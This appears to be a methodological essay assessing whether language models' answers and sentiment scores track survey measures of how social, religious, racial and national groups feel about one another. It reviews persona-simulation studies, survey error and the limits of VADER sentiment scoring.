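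Margins of error cover only the chance error from random sampling. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, but many people decline to join or drop out later. In the 2022 survey, 91% of the panellists whom Pew invited took part, but the response rate was 3% once people who had declined to join or dropped out were counted. Weighting can correct for having too few Republicans or too few people without a degree, but not for people who dislike religious minorities being less willing to join than others of the same age, education and party, if that is the case.

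### When the survey took place

Attitudes toward some groups change quickly. Between 2014 and 2017, the average thermometer rating for Muslims in Pew Research Center's surveys rose from 40 to 48, and the rating for atheists rose from 41 to 50. The rating for evangelicals stayed at 61. Views of the Israeli people have recently become less favourable. *Appendix* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that the share with a favourable view fell from 62% in 2022 to 43% in 2026 among Democrats and people who lean Democratic, and from 77% to 65% among Republicans and people who lean Republican.

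A model trained on text from many years has no single survey date it should match. If it rates Israelis as warmly as Democrats did in 2022, its rating may be accurate for 2022 but out of date now. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with surveys that asked the same question in several years.

In 2017, Mormons had an average thermometer rating of 54, above atheists at 50, according to the news agency JTA. In 2022, when the question was about favourability instead, Mormons had the lowest net favourability of the seven groups surveyed. Opinion may have shifted in those five years, or the new question may have changed the order.

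Pew Research Center's *Many Americans express negative views on U.S. Muslims* reports that 42% of adults in 2026 said Muslims have a negative impact on the country. In 2022, 22% had an unfavourable view of Muslims. People may judge a group's impact differently from how they feel about its members, so we can't use these two numbers to measure how much attitudes have worsened.

### Whether people admit dislike

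People may give an interviewer a kinder answer than they would give in private, a tendency known as *social desirability bias*. Researchers can look for it by comparing answers from interviews with answers from questionnaires that people complete alone. Pew Research Center uses the term *mode effect* for a difference in answers caused by the method of asking.

Pew Research Center's *Methods can matter* (2015) describes an experiment in which two randomly selected groups answered the same 60 questions, one by phone and the other online. The results differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, but some gaps were much larger. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 36% told a phone interviewer that they had a very unfavourable view of Hillary Clinton, compared with 53% online.

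The experiment also showed that mode can affect rater groups in opposite ways. By phone, 71% of Black respondents and 50% of White respondents said that Black people faced a lot of discrimination. Online, the figures were 86% and 37%. The gap between the groups was 21 points by phone and 49 points online. Respondents may have softened their answers on the phone to avoid an awkward conversation. These questions were about discrimination, not warmth, but a similar pattern in warmth ratings would be a serious problem for a study of group pairs because it would change the differences the study measures.

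Evidence on warmth itself suggests smaller effects. Guggenheim, McClain and colleagues (2019) compared the face-to-face and online versions of a large US election survey in *Comparing Face-to-face and Web Modes in the ANES 2016 Time Series Study*. The average rating for Muslims was 55.6 face to face and 54.0 online, and for Jews it was 70.6 and 71.1. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Ratings of Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans were also nearly the same, but that is weak evidence because the face-to-face respondents entered those answers privately on a computer. The survey also recruited the two sets of respondents separately, so differences between the people could have hidden a mode effect.

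*The Impact of Social Desirability Pressures on Whites' Endorsement of Racial Stereotypes* (Stark, van Maaren and colleagues, 2019) compares two interviews with the same 1,009 White Americans. Before the 2008 election, they privately rated how hardworking and intelligent racial groups were. After it, they answered the same questions aloud. The share who rated White people as more hardworking than Black people was 49% in private and 45% aloud. However, respondents also rated White people as less hardworking in private than aloud. A wish to hide prejudice against Black people wouldn't explain that. Opinion may also have changed between the interviews, since the country had just elected its first Black president. A separate survey that used private questionnaires both times found a drop of 3.4 points over the same period.

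Researchers can also use a *list experiment*, which hides each person's answers even from the researchers. They show a random half of the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers can then estimate how many people hide their view by comparing this figure with the percentage who agree when asked directly.

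*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined the results of hundreds of such experiments. In nine experiments on racial prejudice, direct questions found about 4 points more prejudice than the lists did, the opposite of what hidden prejudice would produce. The paper's *Errata* gives a 95% interval of −2.4 to +9.5 points, so the true average difference could be zero. In 12 experiments on religious prejudice, direct questions found about 1 point less, again with an interval that includes zero. Respondents were much less frank about authoritarian governments, overstating their support by about 14 points on average. The reassuring results on prejudice may therefore not hold in countries where an honest answer could be dangerous.

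List experiments are imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that it takes about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. They cautiously conclude that they can rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases, but not smaller ones. *Answering Questions About Race*, a study of the 2012 and 2016 election surveys, found contrary evidence. Its respondents tended to report less racial animosity to interviewers than they did online.

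Together, these studies make it unlikely that US surveys miss much hidden dislike of racial and religious groups. A bias of a few points is still possible. It would matter little when comparing Jews and Mormons in the 2022 survey, but it could easily reverse the order of atheists and Muslims.

### What public opinion is when half the public has no view

In the 2022 survey, 59% of adults expressed neither a favourable nor an unfavourable view of Muslims. Answers like this can have several causes. Some people know little about the group they are asked to rate. Among those who didn't personally know a mainline Protestant, 79% gave no opinion of mainline Protestants. Tevington suggested in Religion News Service's *Americans like Jews, Catholics and mainline Protestants. Evangelicals, not so much* that people may also dislike rating entire groups or fear stereotyping. Others may be hiding an unfavourable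 view.

How much this matters depends on what public opinion is. One answer is that public opinion is what a representative sample of people say when a survey asks them. On this view, the 59% is correct apart from sampling error, and a model that gives a different figure in reply to the same question is wrong. This is a sensible standard for a company that wants to replace a poll, since the poll's result is what it would otherwise have paid for.

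On this view, a model has to match the survey's favourable, unfavourable and neutral shares, not just its net figure. Suppose a model estimates that 45% of Americans view Muslims favourably, 50% unfavourably and 5% neutrally. Its net figure of −5 matches the survey's, but its estimates imply that nearly all Americans take a side and are almost evenly split, while most people in the survey took no side.

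The other answer is that people have attitudes whether or not anyone asks about them, and that a survey is one imperfect sign of those attitudes, along with how people vote, whom they befriend and what they say in private. Blair and colleagues need this kind of assumption to define bias, because they treat each respondent as having a true value that their answer may misstate. They acknowledge that the assumption fails if people have no specific attitude, even if they would answer the question. Many of the 59% could have no specific attitude.

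If a survey is only a sign of what people think, a disagreement between it and a model doesn't settle which is wrong. Suppose a survey puts the public's net view of Muslims at −5 and a model puts it at −30. The model may have learned from its training text about hostility that people hide from pollsters, but this would explain the whole gap only if a quarter of all adults were hiding an unfavourable view behind a neutral answer. That is hard to reconcile with the list experiments, although those tested particular statements and not neutral ratings. Hidden dislike would be a plausible explanation if the model's estimate were −10.

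Even then, the argument needs evidence from outside both the model and the survey. To choose between private and spoken answers, Stark and colleagues checked which better predicted related attitudes, including views on racial policy and the results of a test of automatic reactions to Black and White faces. The spoken answers did at least as well, so there was no reason to treat the private ones as more truthful. A researcher who believes that a model's scores reflect hidden hostility could similarly check whether they predict discrimination in hiring or housing better than the survey does. Without such a check, the researcher could call the model accurate whether or not it matched the survey, because any mismatch could be attributed to errors in the survey.

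## What it takes for a model's score to track opinion

Even when the survey is sound, a model can agree with it in one respect and disagree in another. Saying that a model tracks opinion could mean any of five things, each with its own measure.

| Standard | Measure | Perfect result |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Spearman correlation between the model's numbers and the survey's | 1 |
| Same level | Mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the two sets of numbers, whichever is higher | 0 |
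| Same spread | Standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the respondents' answers | 1 |
| Same differences between subgroups | Regression coefficients from the model's answers and from the survey | Equal coefficients |
| Same movement over time | Change between two dates in the model's figure and in the survey's | Equal changes |

The *standard deviation* describes how far individual answers typically lie from their average. To calculate it, a researcher squares each answer's distance from the average, averages the squares and takes the square root. A *regression coefficient* estimates how much ratings differ between people who differ in one characteristic, such as age, but are alike in the other characteristics in the analysis. If the analysis includes only whether someone is younger or older, the coefficient is the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

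In this invented example, four people rate a group on a thermometer and two models try to reproduce their ratings:

| Respondent | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger person 1 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Younger person 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Older person 1 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Older person 2 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

All three columns average 50, so both models get the group's overall level right. Model A has no spread, while the survey has a standard deviation of 22.4. Model B has the right spread but gives the warm ratings to the wrong people. Younger people are 40 points warmer than older people in the survey and 40 points colder in Model B. Even a model that copied the survey column exactly would fail on movement if it gave the same ratings a year later, after everyone had cooled by 10 points.

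A model can also meet a later standard in the table without meeting an earlier one. If every rating is 20 points too cold, the order, the spread and the gap between younger and older people can all still be right.

### The right order at the wrong level

In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024) had four models answer as people of ten nationalities. They repeatedly asked each persona whether its opinion of the United States was favourable or unfavourable, then compared the share of favourable replies with Pew's figure for the persona's country. The ten nationalities are the rater groups, and the United States is the only target. Llama-3.1 came closest to Pew's order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.685, but its mean error was about 35 points.

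A correlation of 0.685 suggests that the model had a fair idea of which countries like the United States more. The individual results show otherwise. In this table, rank 1 is the coldest:

| Persona | Pew, % favourable | Pew rank | Llama-3.1, % favourable | Llama-3.1 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 44 | 1 | 96.77 | 2 |
| French | 52 | 2 | 64.24 | 1 |
| Swedish | 55 | 3 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Canadian | 57 | 4.5 | 100 | 6.5 |
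| German | 57 | 4.5 | 100 | 6.5 |
| British | 59 | 6 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Italian | 60 | 7 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Indian | 65 | 8 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Japanese | 73 | 9 | 100 | 6.5 |
| Polish | 93 | 10 | 100 | 6.5 |

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Eight personas tie for places 3 to 10, so each gets the average of those places, 6.5. Multiplying each persona's two distances from the average rank of 5.5 and adding the products gives 39.5. Dividing that by about 57.6, the largest total possible for ranks with this much spread, gives a correlation of 0.685.

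Hungary and France contribute 31.5 of the 39.5. The model gave the other eight countries identical scores, so they contribute 8 however Pew ordered them among themselves, and no correlation could be calculated from them alone. The correlation therefore depends on the model having put Hungary and France below everyone else. It put those two in the wrong order, but correcting that would raise the correlation only to 0.70.

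The result also depends on a few replies. Only about 3% of the Hungarian persona's replies were unfavourable, and if those had been favourable, the correlation would have dropped to 0.41. GPT-4o's correlation of −0.06 depends on even fewer. Nine of its personas were at 100%, and the British one was at 99.67%, the equivalent of one unfavourable reply in 300. Even without ties, a correlation based on ten data points would have wide uncertainty.

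A program that always printed 50% would have come much closer to Pew's percentages than any of the four models, with a mean error of 12.7 points. Part of the problem may be that Pew's figure is a share of different people, whereas the model's is a share of repeated replies from one persona. For example, 57% of Canadians had a favourable view, so a model that always gave the most likely answer for a Canadian would answer "favourable" 100% of the time. This can't explain the results for the Hungarian persona, because fewer than half of Hungarians had a favourable view. Kamruzzaman and Kim attribute the models' high figures to a general bias toward positive answers.

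They also tested the opposite direction by asking an American persona about ten countries and comparing the replies with a Gallup poll. The correlations were higher, from 0.80 to 0.88, but almost all the models' answers were 0% or 100%. Gemma and Llama-3.1 gave 100% to Canada, the UK, France, Japan, India and Mexico, and 0% to Russia, Iran, Iraq and North Korea. That split has a correlation of 0.855 with Gallup's figures and a mean error of 18 points.

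Ten countries form 45 pairs. Splitting them into six popular and four unpopular countries ranks 24 pairs correctly and leaves the other 21 tied. For example, Canada, which 88% of Americans viewed favourably, ties with Mexico, at 59%. The other two models departed from this split in only a few replies. GPT-4o gave Iraq 1.49%, which raised the correlation to 0.877 because Iraq was the best liked of the four unpopular countries. Mistral gave 3% to Russia, which tied with North Korea as the least liked country, and Mistral's correlation was 0.801.

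The split contains information about American opinion, and it would be enough for someone who only needs to know which countries are unpopular. But anyone who follows the news could probably produce it, and it would be of little use for groups with similar ratings, such as the racial and ethnic groups in Pew's thermometer survey.

In a less direct method, Kamruzzaman and Kim gave each persona hundreds of adjectives, one at a time, and asked which nation came to mind. They scored each country by the share of positive adjectives among those that prompted its name. Averaged over the four models, this reduced the mean error for views of the United States from 36.9 to 15.3 points, but it also lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.30. A researcher could make either method look better by reporting only one of these measures. The higher correlation deserves little weight, since nine of the ten averages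 behind it lie between 98.9% and 100%.

### The right average with too little spread

A model can get the order and the average roughly right and still misrepresent the people behind them. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, collect examples of simulated samples with this error. The example closest to attitudes between groups used thermometer ratings from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. For each of 7,530 respondents from 2016 or 2020, the researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo a persona with the same age, race, gender, education, income, party and several other characteristics. They collected 30 sets of ratings per persona, covering groups that included Black, White, Hispanic and Asian Americans, Muslims, Christians and Jews.

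The simulated ratings put the groups in largely the right order, and every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one. One standard deviation is a generous margin, because individual ratings of a group vary so much. The simulated ratings varied far less than the real ones for some groups, especially racial and religious groups.

Too little spread in simulated data can mislead a researcher who cares only about averages. Suppose she wants to know how many partisans to interview to show that their preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. The number depends on the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. In the real ANES data, the preference grew by 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, so she would need about 300 people for a 99% chance of detecting the change. In the simulated data, it grew by 12.5 points with a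 standard deviation of 16.1, which implies that 33 people would be enough, though a survey that small would probably miss the real change.

A model can get average opinion right but show too little spread if it always gives the average answer of people who share the persona's characteristics. Its overall average will be exactly right, since the subgroup averages combine into the overall one, but it will miss all the variation among people with the same characteristics.

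*Answering the persona, not the person* built 14,000 personas from real respondents in the European Social Survey and compared the personas' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. Among the real respondents, the characteristics in the persona accounted for only 19% of the variance in answers. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a model that always gave the exact subgroup average would have a standard deviation only 44% as large as the human one (the square root of 0.19). A model's answers therefore become less like those of a sample of people as it gets better at giving the typical answer for a short description.

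The two models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, gave imperfect subgroup averages. Differences between personas produced variation equal to 62% and 47% of the human variance, respectively, when the correct figure was 19%. So the models exaggerated the differences between kinds of people and lost most of the differences within each kind. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for the profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person whose profile they used.

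Repeating the questions doesn't restore the missing variation. When the researchers repeatedly asked the same personas the same questions, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people with the same profile. Raising the model's *temperature*, which makes it more likely to choose less probable words, may not help much either. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Grok models and found that changing the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 or 1.0 moved the averages by at most about 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4 and changed the standard deviations only modestly.

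Newer models can have too much spread as well as too little. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 Americans would answer two questions about vaccines. On whether vaccines are safe, the standard deviation of GPT-5.4-mini's predictions was about half that of the real answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 28% too large. Claude predicted that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did.

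Gemini 3 Flash's standard deviation on this question was within 5% of the real respondents', and its average was also close. Yet it put 63% of people in a single category and only 1% in the neutral one, which 26% of real respondents chose. The other two models also rarely gave the neutral answer. If models do the same with social groups, they will misrepresent opinion on questions such as Pew's on Muslims, where most Americans took neither side. The ratio of standard deviations can't reveal this, so researchers also need to compare the share of people who gave each answer.

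Improving a model on one standard can make it worse on another. Huang and Lee tried casual and formal prompts, and varied where party appeared in the persona. On a question about confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompts made Claude's predictions agree more closely with individual respondents' answers, on a measure that accounts for how far apart two answers are. But they also made the overall distribution of its answers less accurate. The other two models did not show this conflict.

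*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of newer models. It compared nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with people in twenty datasets. The company Artificial Societies funded the work. The tests include ANES thermometer ratings of four groups: police, transgender people, scientists and Jews. Of these groups, the ChatGPT experiment included only Jews. But the clearest findings about how the models use a rating scale come from questions about immigration in a British survey.

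On one of those questions, people used all eleven positions from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. All nine models left out some positions that people used. If a model answered a thermometer question this way, its average rating of a group could be about right even though none of its answers expressed dislike. Chidichimo and colleagues also found that models that did well on one test didn't necessarily do well on others. On personality questions, for example, Qwen3.8-27B came closest to the human distribution of answers in one dataset, but in another it contradicted itself more often than any other model, and three times as often as people did.

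### The right spread in the wrong places

Even when the spread of a model's ratings is about right, the variation can come from the wrong differences between people. Suppose Democrats rate a group at 70 and Republicans rate it at 50, and the two parties are equally large. A model that gives 85 and 35 has the right average, 60, but its gap between the parties is 50 points instead of 20.

In the ANES experiment with ChatGPT, the overall averages hid errors within subgroups. Among respondents grouped by race and party, average ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives were often wrong by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for instance, were too warm toward liberals and too cold toward conservatives.

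The researchers ran the same regression on the real and the simulated ratings, for 11 target groups in each of two years. They found that 48% of the coefficients differed by more than chance would explain, and that 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher who used the simulated data would therefore have got the direction wrong for about 15% of all the coefficients, perhaps finding that older people were warmer toward a group than younger people when they were colder. The coefficients for political ideology were the most accurate. Those for party were generally too large, and those for other characteristics were much less reliable.

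Adding political details to the personas greatly reduced the errors in ratings of Muslims, gay people and the parties, but made little difference for other racial and religious groups. Better political personas are therefore unlikely to be enough to study attitudes between ethnic groups.

High overall agreement can also hide almost no agreement within one subgroup. Tigre and Souto cite an early GPT-3 simulation whose overall correlations with real ANES respondents were between 0.90 and 0.94, but whose correlation among political independents in 2020 was about 0.02. The model may have relied mostly on party, which would have left it with little information about people who had none.

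More recent models still exaggerate party differences. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models personas that matched real respondents in three US surveys of political opinion. They tested GPT-6.1-Sol on one of these, a set of 14 questions about climate policy, taxes and other issues. These are its results and Qwen3.8-27B's on the same survey, with the human figure set to 1:

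| Measure | GPT-6.1-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 2.23 | 1.84 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 7.56 | 3.18 |
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 4.65 | 1.73 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, did worst on every measure. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one request, while the other models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its later ones more consistent with them.

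Bang and colleagues also compared separate samples of real people, which shows how close to 1 a perfect model's ratio would probably be. The gap between the parties in one sample was 0.98 to 1.09 times the gap in the other. A ratio of 1.84 or 2.23 is far outside that range. Other tests would benefit from the same check, since even two halves of one survey won't agree perfectly.

Making the answers more random can disguise the problem. Higher temperatures and instructions to avoid stereotypes weakened the exaggerated links between opinions, but mainly because they made each persona less consistent. When real people answered the same questions again ten days later, they mostly answered similarly. With these changes, Qwen's personas were only 33 to 59% as consistent as people. People's answers vary largely because of lasting differences between individuals, which random answers can't reproduce.

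Adjusting each party's answers to match published survey results removes the excess gap by design. But the difference between the parties then comes from the survey, so it is no longer evidence that the model captured it. The same caution applies when researchers use past surveys to correct simulated averages, as *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does with ANES thermometer ratings from 2016 and 2020.

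For group pairs, the subgroup standard is the most important of the five, because each rater group is a subgroup. For example, comparing how warmly Black and White Americans feel toward Asian Americans means comparing two subgroups. Rank agreement would fall if a model reversed some of these differences, but not if it doubled all of them, because the rater groups would stay in the right order. The 2026 results on party come from policy questions, so they don't show how large either error would be for warmth toward ethnic or religious groups.

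### Following opinion as it moves

Tracking something usually means following it as it changes, but all the tests so far compare a model with opinion at one time. Testing whether a model follows changes in opinion requires at least two surveys that ask the same question of the same population and show a change larger than the margin of error for the difference between them. If each survey has 1,000 equally weighted respondents and a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 3.1 points for each survey and 4.4 points for the difference. A 3-point change between them could therefore be sampling error, and a model that shows no change may still be right.

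Parikh and colleagues used a dataset of answers that researchers had collected from models almost every day for several months during the 2024 US election. Many of the models gave the same figure for Kamala Harris's favourability for days at a time. GPT-4o's figure for Donald Trump never changed, while the figure from Claude Sonnet with internet access changed almost daily. Internet access generally made the predictions vary more, but it did not consistently bring them closer to the polls.

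A model's score must be able to change if it is to track opinion, but daily changes may only be reactions to the latest news. The five polls in the study can't show which models' scores moved correctly, because the polls differed in more than their dates. Three sampled all adults, one registered voters and one likely voters. Two took place on the same five days in August, yet the models' figures for Trump were consistently below one and as much as 10 to 15% above the other. Since polls on the same dates differed that much, a change from one pollster's August figure to another's October figure is weak evidence that opinion moved.

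The errors in level are also harder to interpret because the prompt was to predict how voters would answer an exit poll after the election. A prediction that allowed for Harris becoming more popular by November would reasonably be higher than an August poll. That could explain some of the overestimate of her favourability, but probably not the predictions above 80%. The study is also limited in what it can show about social groups, because Harris and Trump are individual politicians who were in the middle of a campaign, which produces far more news and polling about them than most ethnic or religious groups receive.

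A model's answers can also change when opinion does not. The researchers who simulated the ANES respondents ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo between the last two runs. In July, the coldest ratings were warmer than in April and the warmest were colder, even though the prompt described the same people in the same survey years. Someone who plotted these ratings by date might have concluded that Americans were becoming more moderate. A researcher measuring changes in opinion should ask one fixed version of a model about different years, or at least repeat an old question after each update.

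In *Debiasing International Attitudes*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated American opinion of China from 2005 to 2025 and compared the results with Pew's annual surveys. They created 50 personas from survey and social media data. For each year, every persona chose five real news articles about China to read, updated its views and then rated China on a four-point scale.

With GPT-4o, the simulated ratings fell at about the same rate as the real ones but were much too negative, with a mean error of 28.9%. In the most accurate version, a second copy of the model criticised each article before the persona considered it, which halved the error to 14.3%. With Qwen3-14b, the trend depended on the version of the simulation, and the error ranged from 24.9% to 51%.

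Matching a long decline is a fairly easy test. Any two series that fall steadily for twenty years will correlate highly, whatever makes each fall. Matching the years when opinion changes direction is harder. Sukiennik and colleagues counted a turn as matched if the simulation turned the same way within a year of the survey. Both models matched downward turns much more often than upward ones, which might mean they respond too readily to bad news. Allowing a year on either side makes chance matches more likely, especially for a series that changes direction often.

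The version with the most accurate level was not the best at timing turns. It matched few of the downward turns when the researchers required the exact year. They suggest that the added criticism may have led the personas to drop even justified negative opinions.

Because the personas read each year's news, the simulation tests how a model responds to information the researchers supply. A model asked without the news how Americans felt about China in 2010 and in 2020 has to rely on what it learned in training. Its answers could be better or worse than the simulation's, and testing them would require asking about each year directly.

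## The direct test on pairs of groups, and the argument built on it

Most earlier tests kept at least one side of the pair fixed. Kamruzzaman and Kim varied either the rater nationality or the target country, and Sukiennik and colleagues studied only Americans' attitudes toward China. Tanaka and colleagues varied both sides at once and compared the results with polls. Theirs appears to be the first direct test of whether general-purpose language models can show how one social group feels about another. The five models they used date from 2023, so the figures are out of date, but people could make the same argument about any model.

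### How the test worked

Researchers who tried to reproduce polls had mostly given models personas and the polls' own multiple-choice questions. Tanaka and colleagues suspected that a model might reflect the feelings of a whole group, and that these would appear in free text. They took their criteria from three surveys. For religion and race, they used the 2022 and 2019 Pew surveys discussed above. For nationality, they used a 2022 Japan Press Research Institute poll of about 1,000 people of each nationality.

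| Kind of group | Rater groups | Groups that appear only as targets | Pairs | Survey figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | American, British, Chinese, French, Korean, Thai | Japanese, Russian | 42 | Favourable share |
| Religion | Atheists, Catholics, evangelicals, Jews, mainline Protestants, Mormons | Muslims | 36 | Net favourability |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian, Black, Hispanic, White | None | 12 | Average thermometer rating |

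They left out groups' ratings of themselves, so each of the six rater nationalities has seven targets. The nationality poll offered four answers, from "very favorable" to "not at all favorable", with no neutral option. People without a view had to pick a side or not answer, unlike in the religion survey.

For every pair, the researchers filled in twelve question templates. Six were yes-no questions asking whether one group has good, favourable or positive feelings about the other, or likes, loves or appreciates it. The other six were open, such as "How do French people view Thai people?" Questions about religion and race began with "In the U.S.," because Pew had surveyed Americans. Each model answered every question three times, giving 36 replies per pair and 3,240 per model.

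VADER then scored each reply, and the model's sentiment score for a pair was the average of those scores. The researchers calculated this average for the yes-no questions alone, for the open questions alone, and for a mixture of three questions of each type. The paper labels the mixture "total", but it contains only every other template, so each version uses 18 replies per pair.

Finally, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the sentiment scores and the survey figures, separately for nationality, religion and race. They chose a correlation because the two sets of numbers are on different scales, so the test doesn't measure whether the model's sentiment is too positive or too negative overall.

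### What the five models scored

Each cell gives the correlations for the yes-no questions, the open questions and the mixture, in that order:

| Model | Nationality (42 pairs) | Religion (36 pairs) | Race or ethnicity (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.55, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.52, 0.47 | 0.51, 0.55, 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58, 0.65, 0.62 | 0.21, 0.11, 0.15 | 0.57, 0.41, 0.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.40, 0.27, 0.31 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.41 | 0.09, 0.21, 0.34 |
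| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.49, 0.54, 0.53 | 0.30, 0.39, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.17, 0.30 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.46, 0.42, 0.41 | 0.25, 0.00, 0.07 | 0.01, 0.19, 0.16 |

All 45 correlations are positive, although the smallest is 0.002. The correlations are strongest for nationality. With the mixed questions, the nationality correlations range from 0.31 to 0.62, so the models' scores account for 9% to 39% of the variation in the poll.

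The paper also reports a *p-value* for each correlation, which is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if the model's scores and the survey were unrelated and the pairs were independent of one another. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a relationship. The p-value is below 0.05 for 14 of the 15 nationality correlations, eight of the 15 religion correlations and none of the 15 race correlations. The highest race correlation, GPT-4's 0.57 on the yes-no questions, has a p-value of 0.051. With only 12 pairs, even a fairly high correlation can easily arise by chance.

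A more capable model did not always do better. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on nationality but did much worse on religion, where its correlation for the mixed questions was 0.15, against 0.47 for GPT-3.5. The paper doesn't explain why. GPT-4 may have answered more cautiously or had a less accurate picture of how American religious groups see one another, but the correlations alone can't show which.

Tanaka and colleagues expected open questions to draw out more nuanced sentiment, because newer models tend to avoid direct answers on sensitive subjects. They found no clear difference, with yes-no questions giving the higher correlation in eight of the 15 comparisons and open questions in seven. But the type of question could greatly change a single model's result. On race, Llama 2-Chat 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with one type and 0.17 with the other. The 13B version had a higher correlation with the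 mixture (0.34) than with either type alone (0.09 and 0.21), although the mixture contained no new questions. Differences this large from a change of wording suggest that the individual race results are mostly noise.

### The argument from the correlations

The paper concludes that the models' replies contain the sentiments among social groups and that these align with the real ones. That conclusion needs more than a table of correlations. Although the authors don't set out their reasoning in this form, it depends on five premises:

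- (a) The model's answers express the rater group's sentiment toward the target group.
- (b) The sentiment software reads those answers correctly.
- (c) The correlations are reliable, and would not change much with other pairs or another run.
- (d) The correlations arise because the model has absorbed attitudes between groups.
- (e) The result extends to groups and languages outside the test.

If (a) or (b) is false, the numbers in the correlation do not measure what the model conveys about the pair. It makes sense to examine the software before the answers, because its errors determine how it scores a refusal or a disclaimer.

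### How VADER turns words into a score

*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a dictionary of about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). "Okay" averaged 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The software looks up each word of a text, adjusts the values with a few rules about grammar and emphasis, and adds them up, treating words not in the dictionary as zero.

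On tweets, which the tool was built for, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, about the same as a typical person's scores did (0.888). But a chatbot's reply about Asian and Black Americans may run to several paragraphs, and it describes other people's feelings, while a tweet usually expresses its author's own.

Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the rules for a widely used version. If a negation such as "not" appears within the three words before a scored word, the software multiplies the scored word's value by −0.74. If the text contains "but", the software halves the values of the words before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. If S is the sum of the adjusted word values, the final score is S ÷ √(S² + 15), which lies between −1 and +1.

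Suppose a model is asked how one group feels about another and gives a hedged answer that mentions both prejudice and respect. To keep the arithmetic simple, let "prejudice" be worth −2 and "respect" +2, and let no other word have a value:

| Reply | Adjusted values | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some feel prejudice, and many feel respect. | −2, +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Some feel prejudice, but many feel respect. | −1, +3 | +2 | +0.46 |
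| Many feel respect, but some feel prejudice. | +1, −3 | −2 | −0.46 |
| Few feel prejudice. | −2 | −2 | −0.46 |
| They do not feel prejudice. | +1.48 | +1.48 | +0.36 |

The top three replies make the same two claims about the group, yet their scores cover almost half of the scale. Although people often put their main point after "but", the rule is a poor guide to how many members of a group feel each way, which is what the survey measures. It also applies only to the word "but", so if the model writes "however" instead, the two values cancel and the score is 0.

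"Few feel prejudice" gets the same score as "Many feel prejudice" would, because "few" isn't on the list of negations. "They do not generally feel any prejudice" also scores −0.46, because "not" comes four words before "prejudice", too far away to affect it.

The yes-no questions create another problem because they contain positive words, which a reply may repeat. For example, if "good" is the only word with a value, the noncommittal reply "Whether Asian people have good feelings about Black people depends on the individual" scores +0.44, the same as a plain statement that they do have good feelings. A reply that they "do not have good feelings" would score −0.34.

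Long replies raise another problem. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* describes the final score as measuring the sentiment of a given sentence, but Tanaka and colleagues describe scoring each response. If they put whole replies through the formula, differences between long replies would largely disappear. A sum of 2 gives 0.46, but a sum of 10 gives 0.93 and a sum of 20 gives 0.98. A long, polite reply can easily reach a sum of 10, and any further warmth would barely change its score. A single "but" would also reweight every word in the reply, including those in other paragraphs.

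### Whose feelings the software scores

VADER ignores which group in a pair holds the feeling and which group the feeling is about. "Asian Americans respect Black Americans" and "Black Americans respect Asian Americans" contain the same words and get the same score. If the model answers a question about Asian Americans' feelings by describing discrimination by White Americans against Black Americans, the score falls, even though the reply contains no sign of coldness from Asian Americans.

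Researchers on language software distinguish the sentiment of a text from its *stance*, which is its position toward a particular target. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the two may differ within the same text. "It is shameful that anyone treats Muslims badly" uses negative words, but its stance toward Muslims is favorable. The premise that the software reads the answers correctly therefore requires VADER to detect stance, which it was not built to do.

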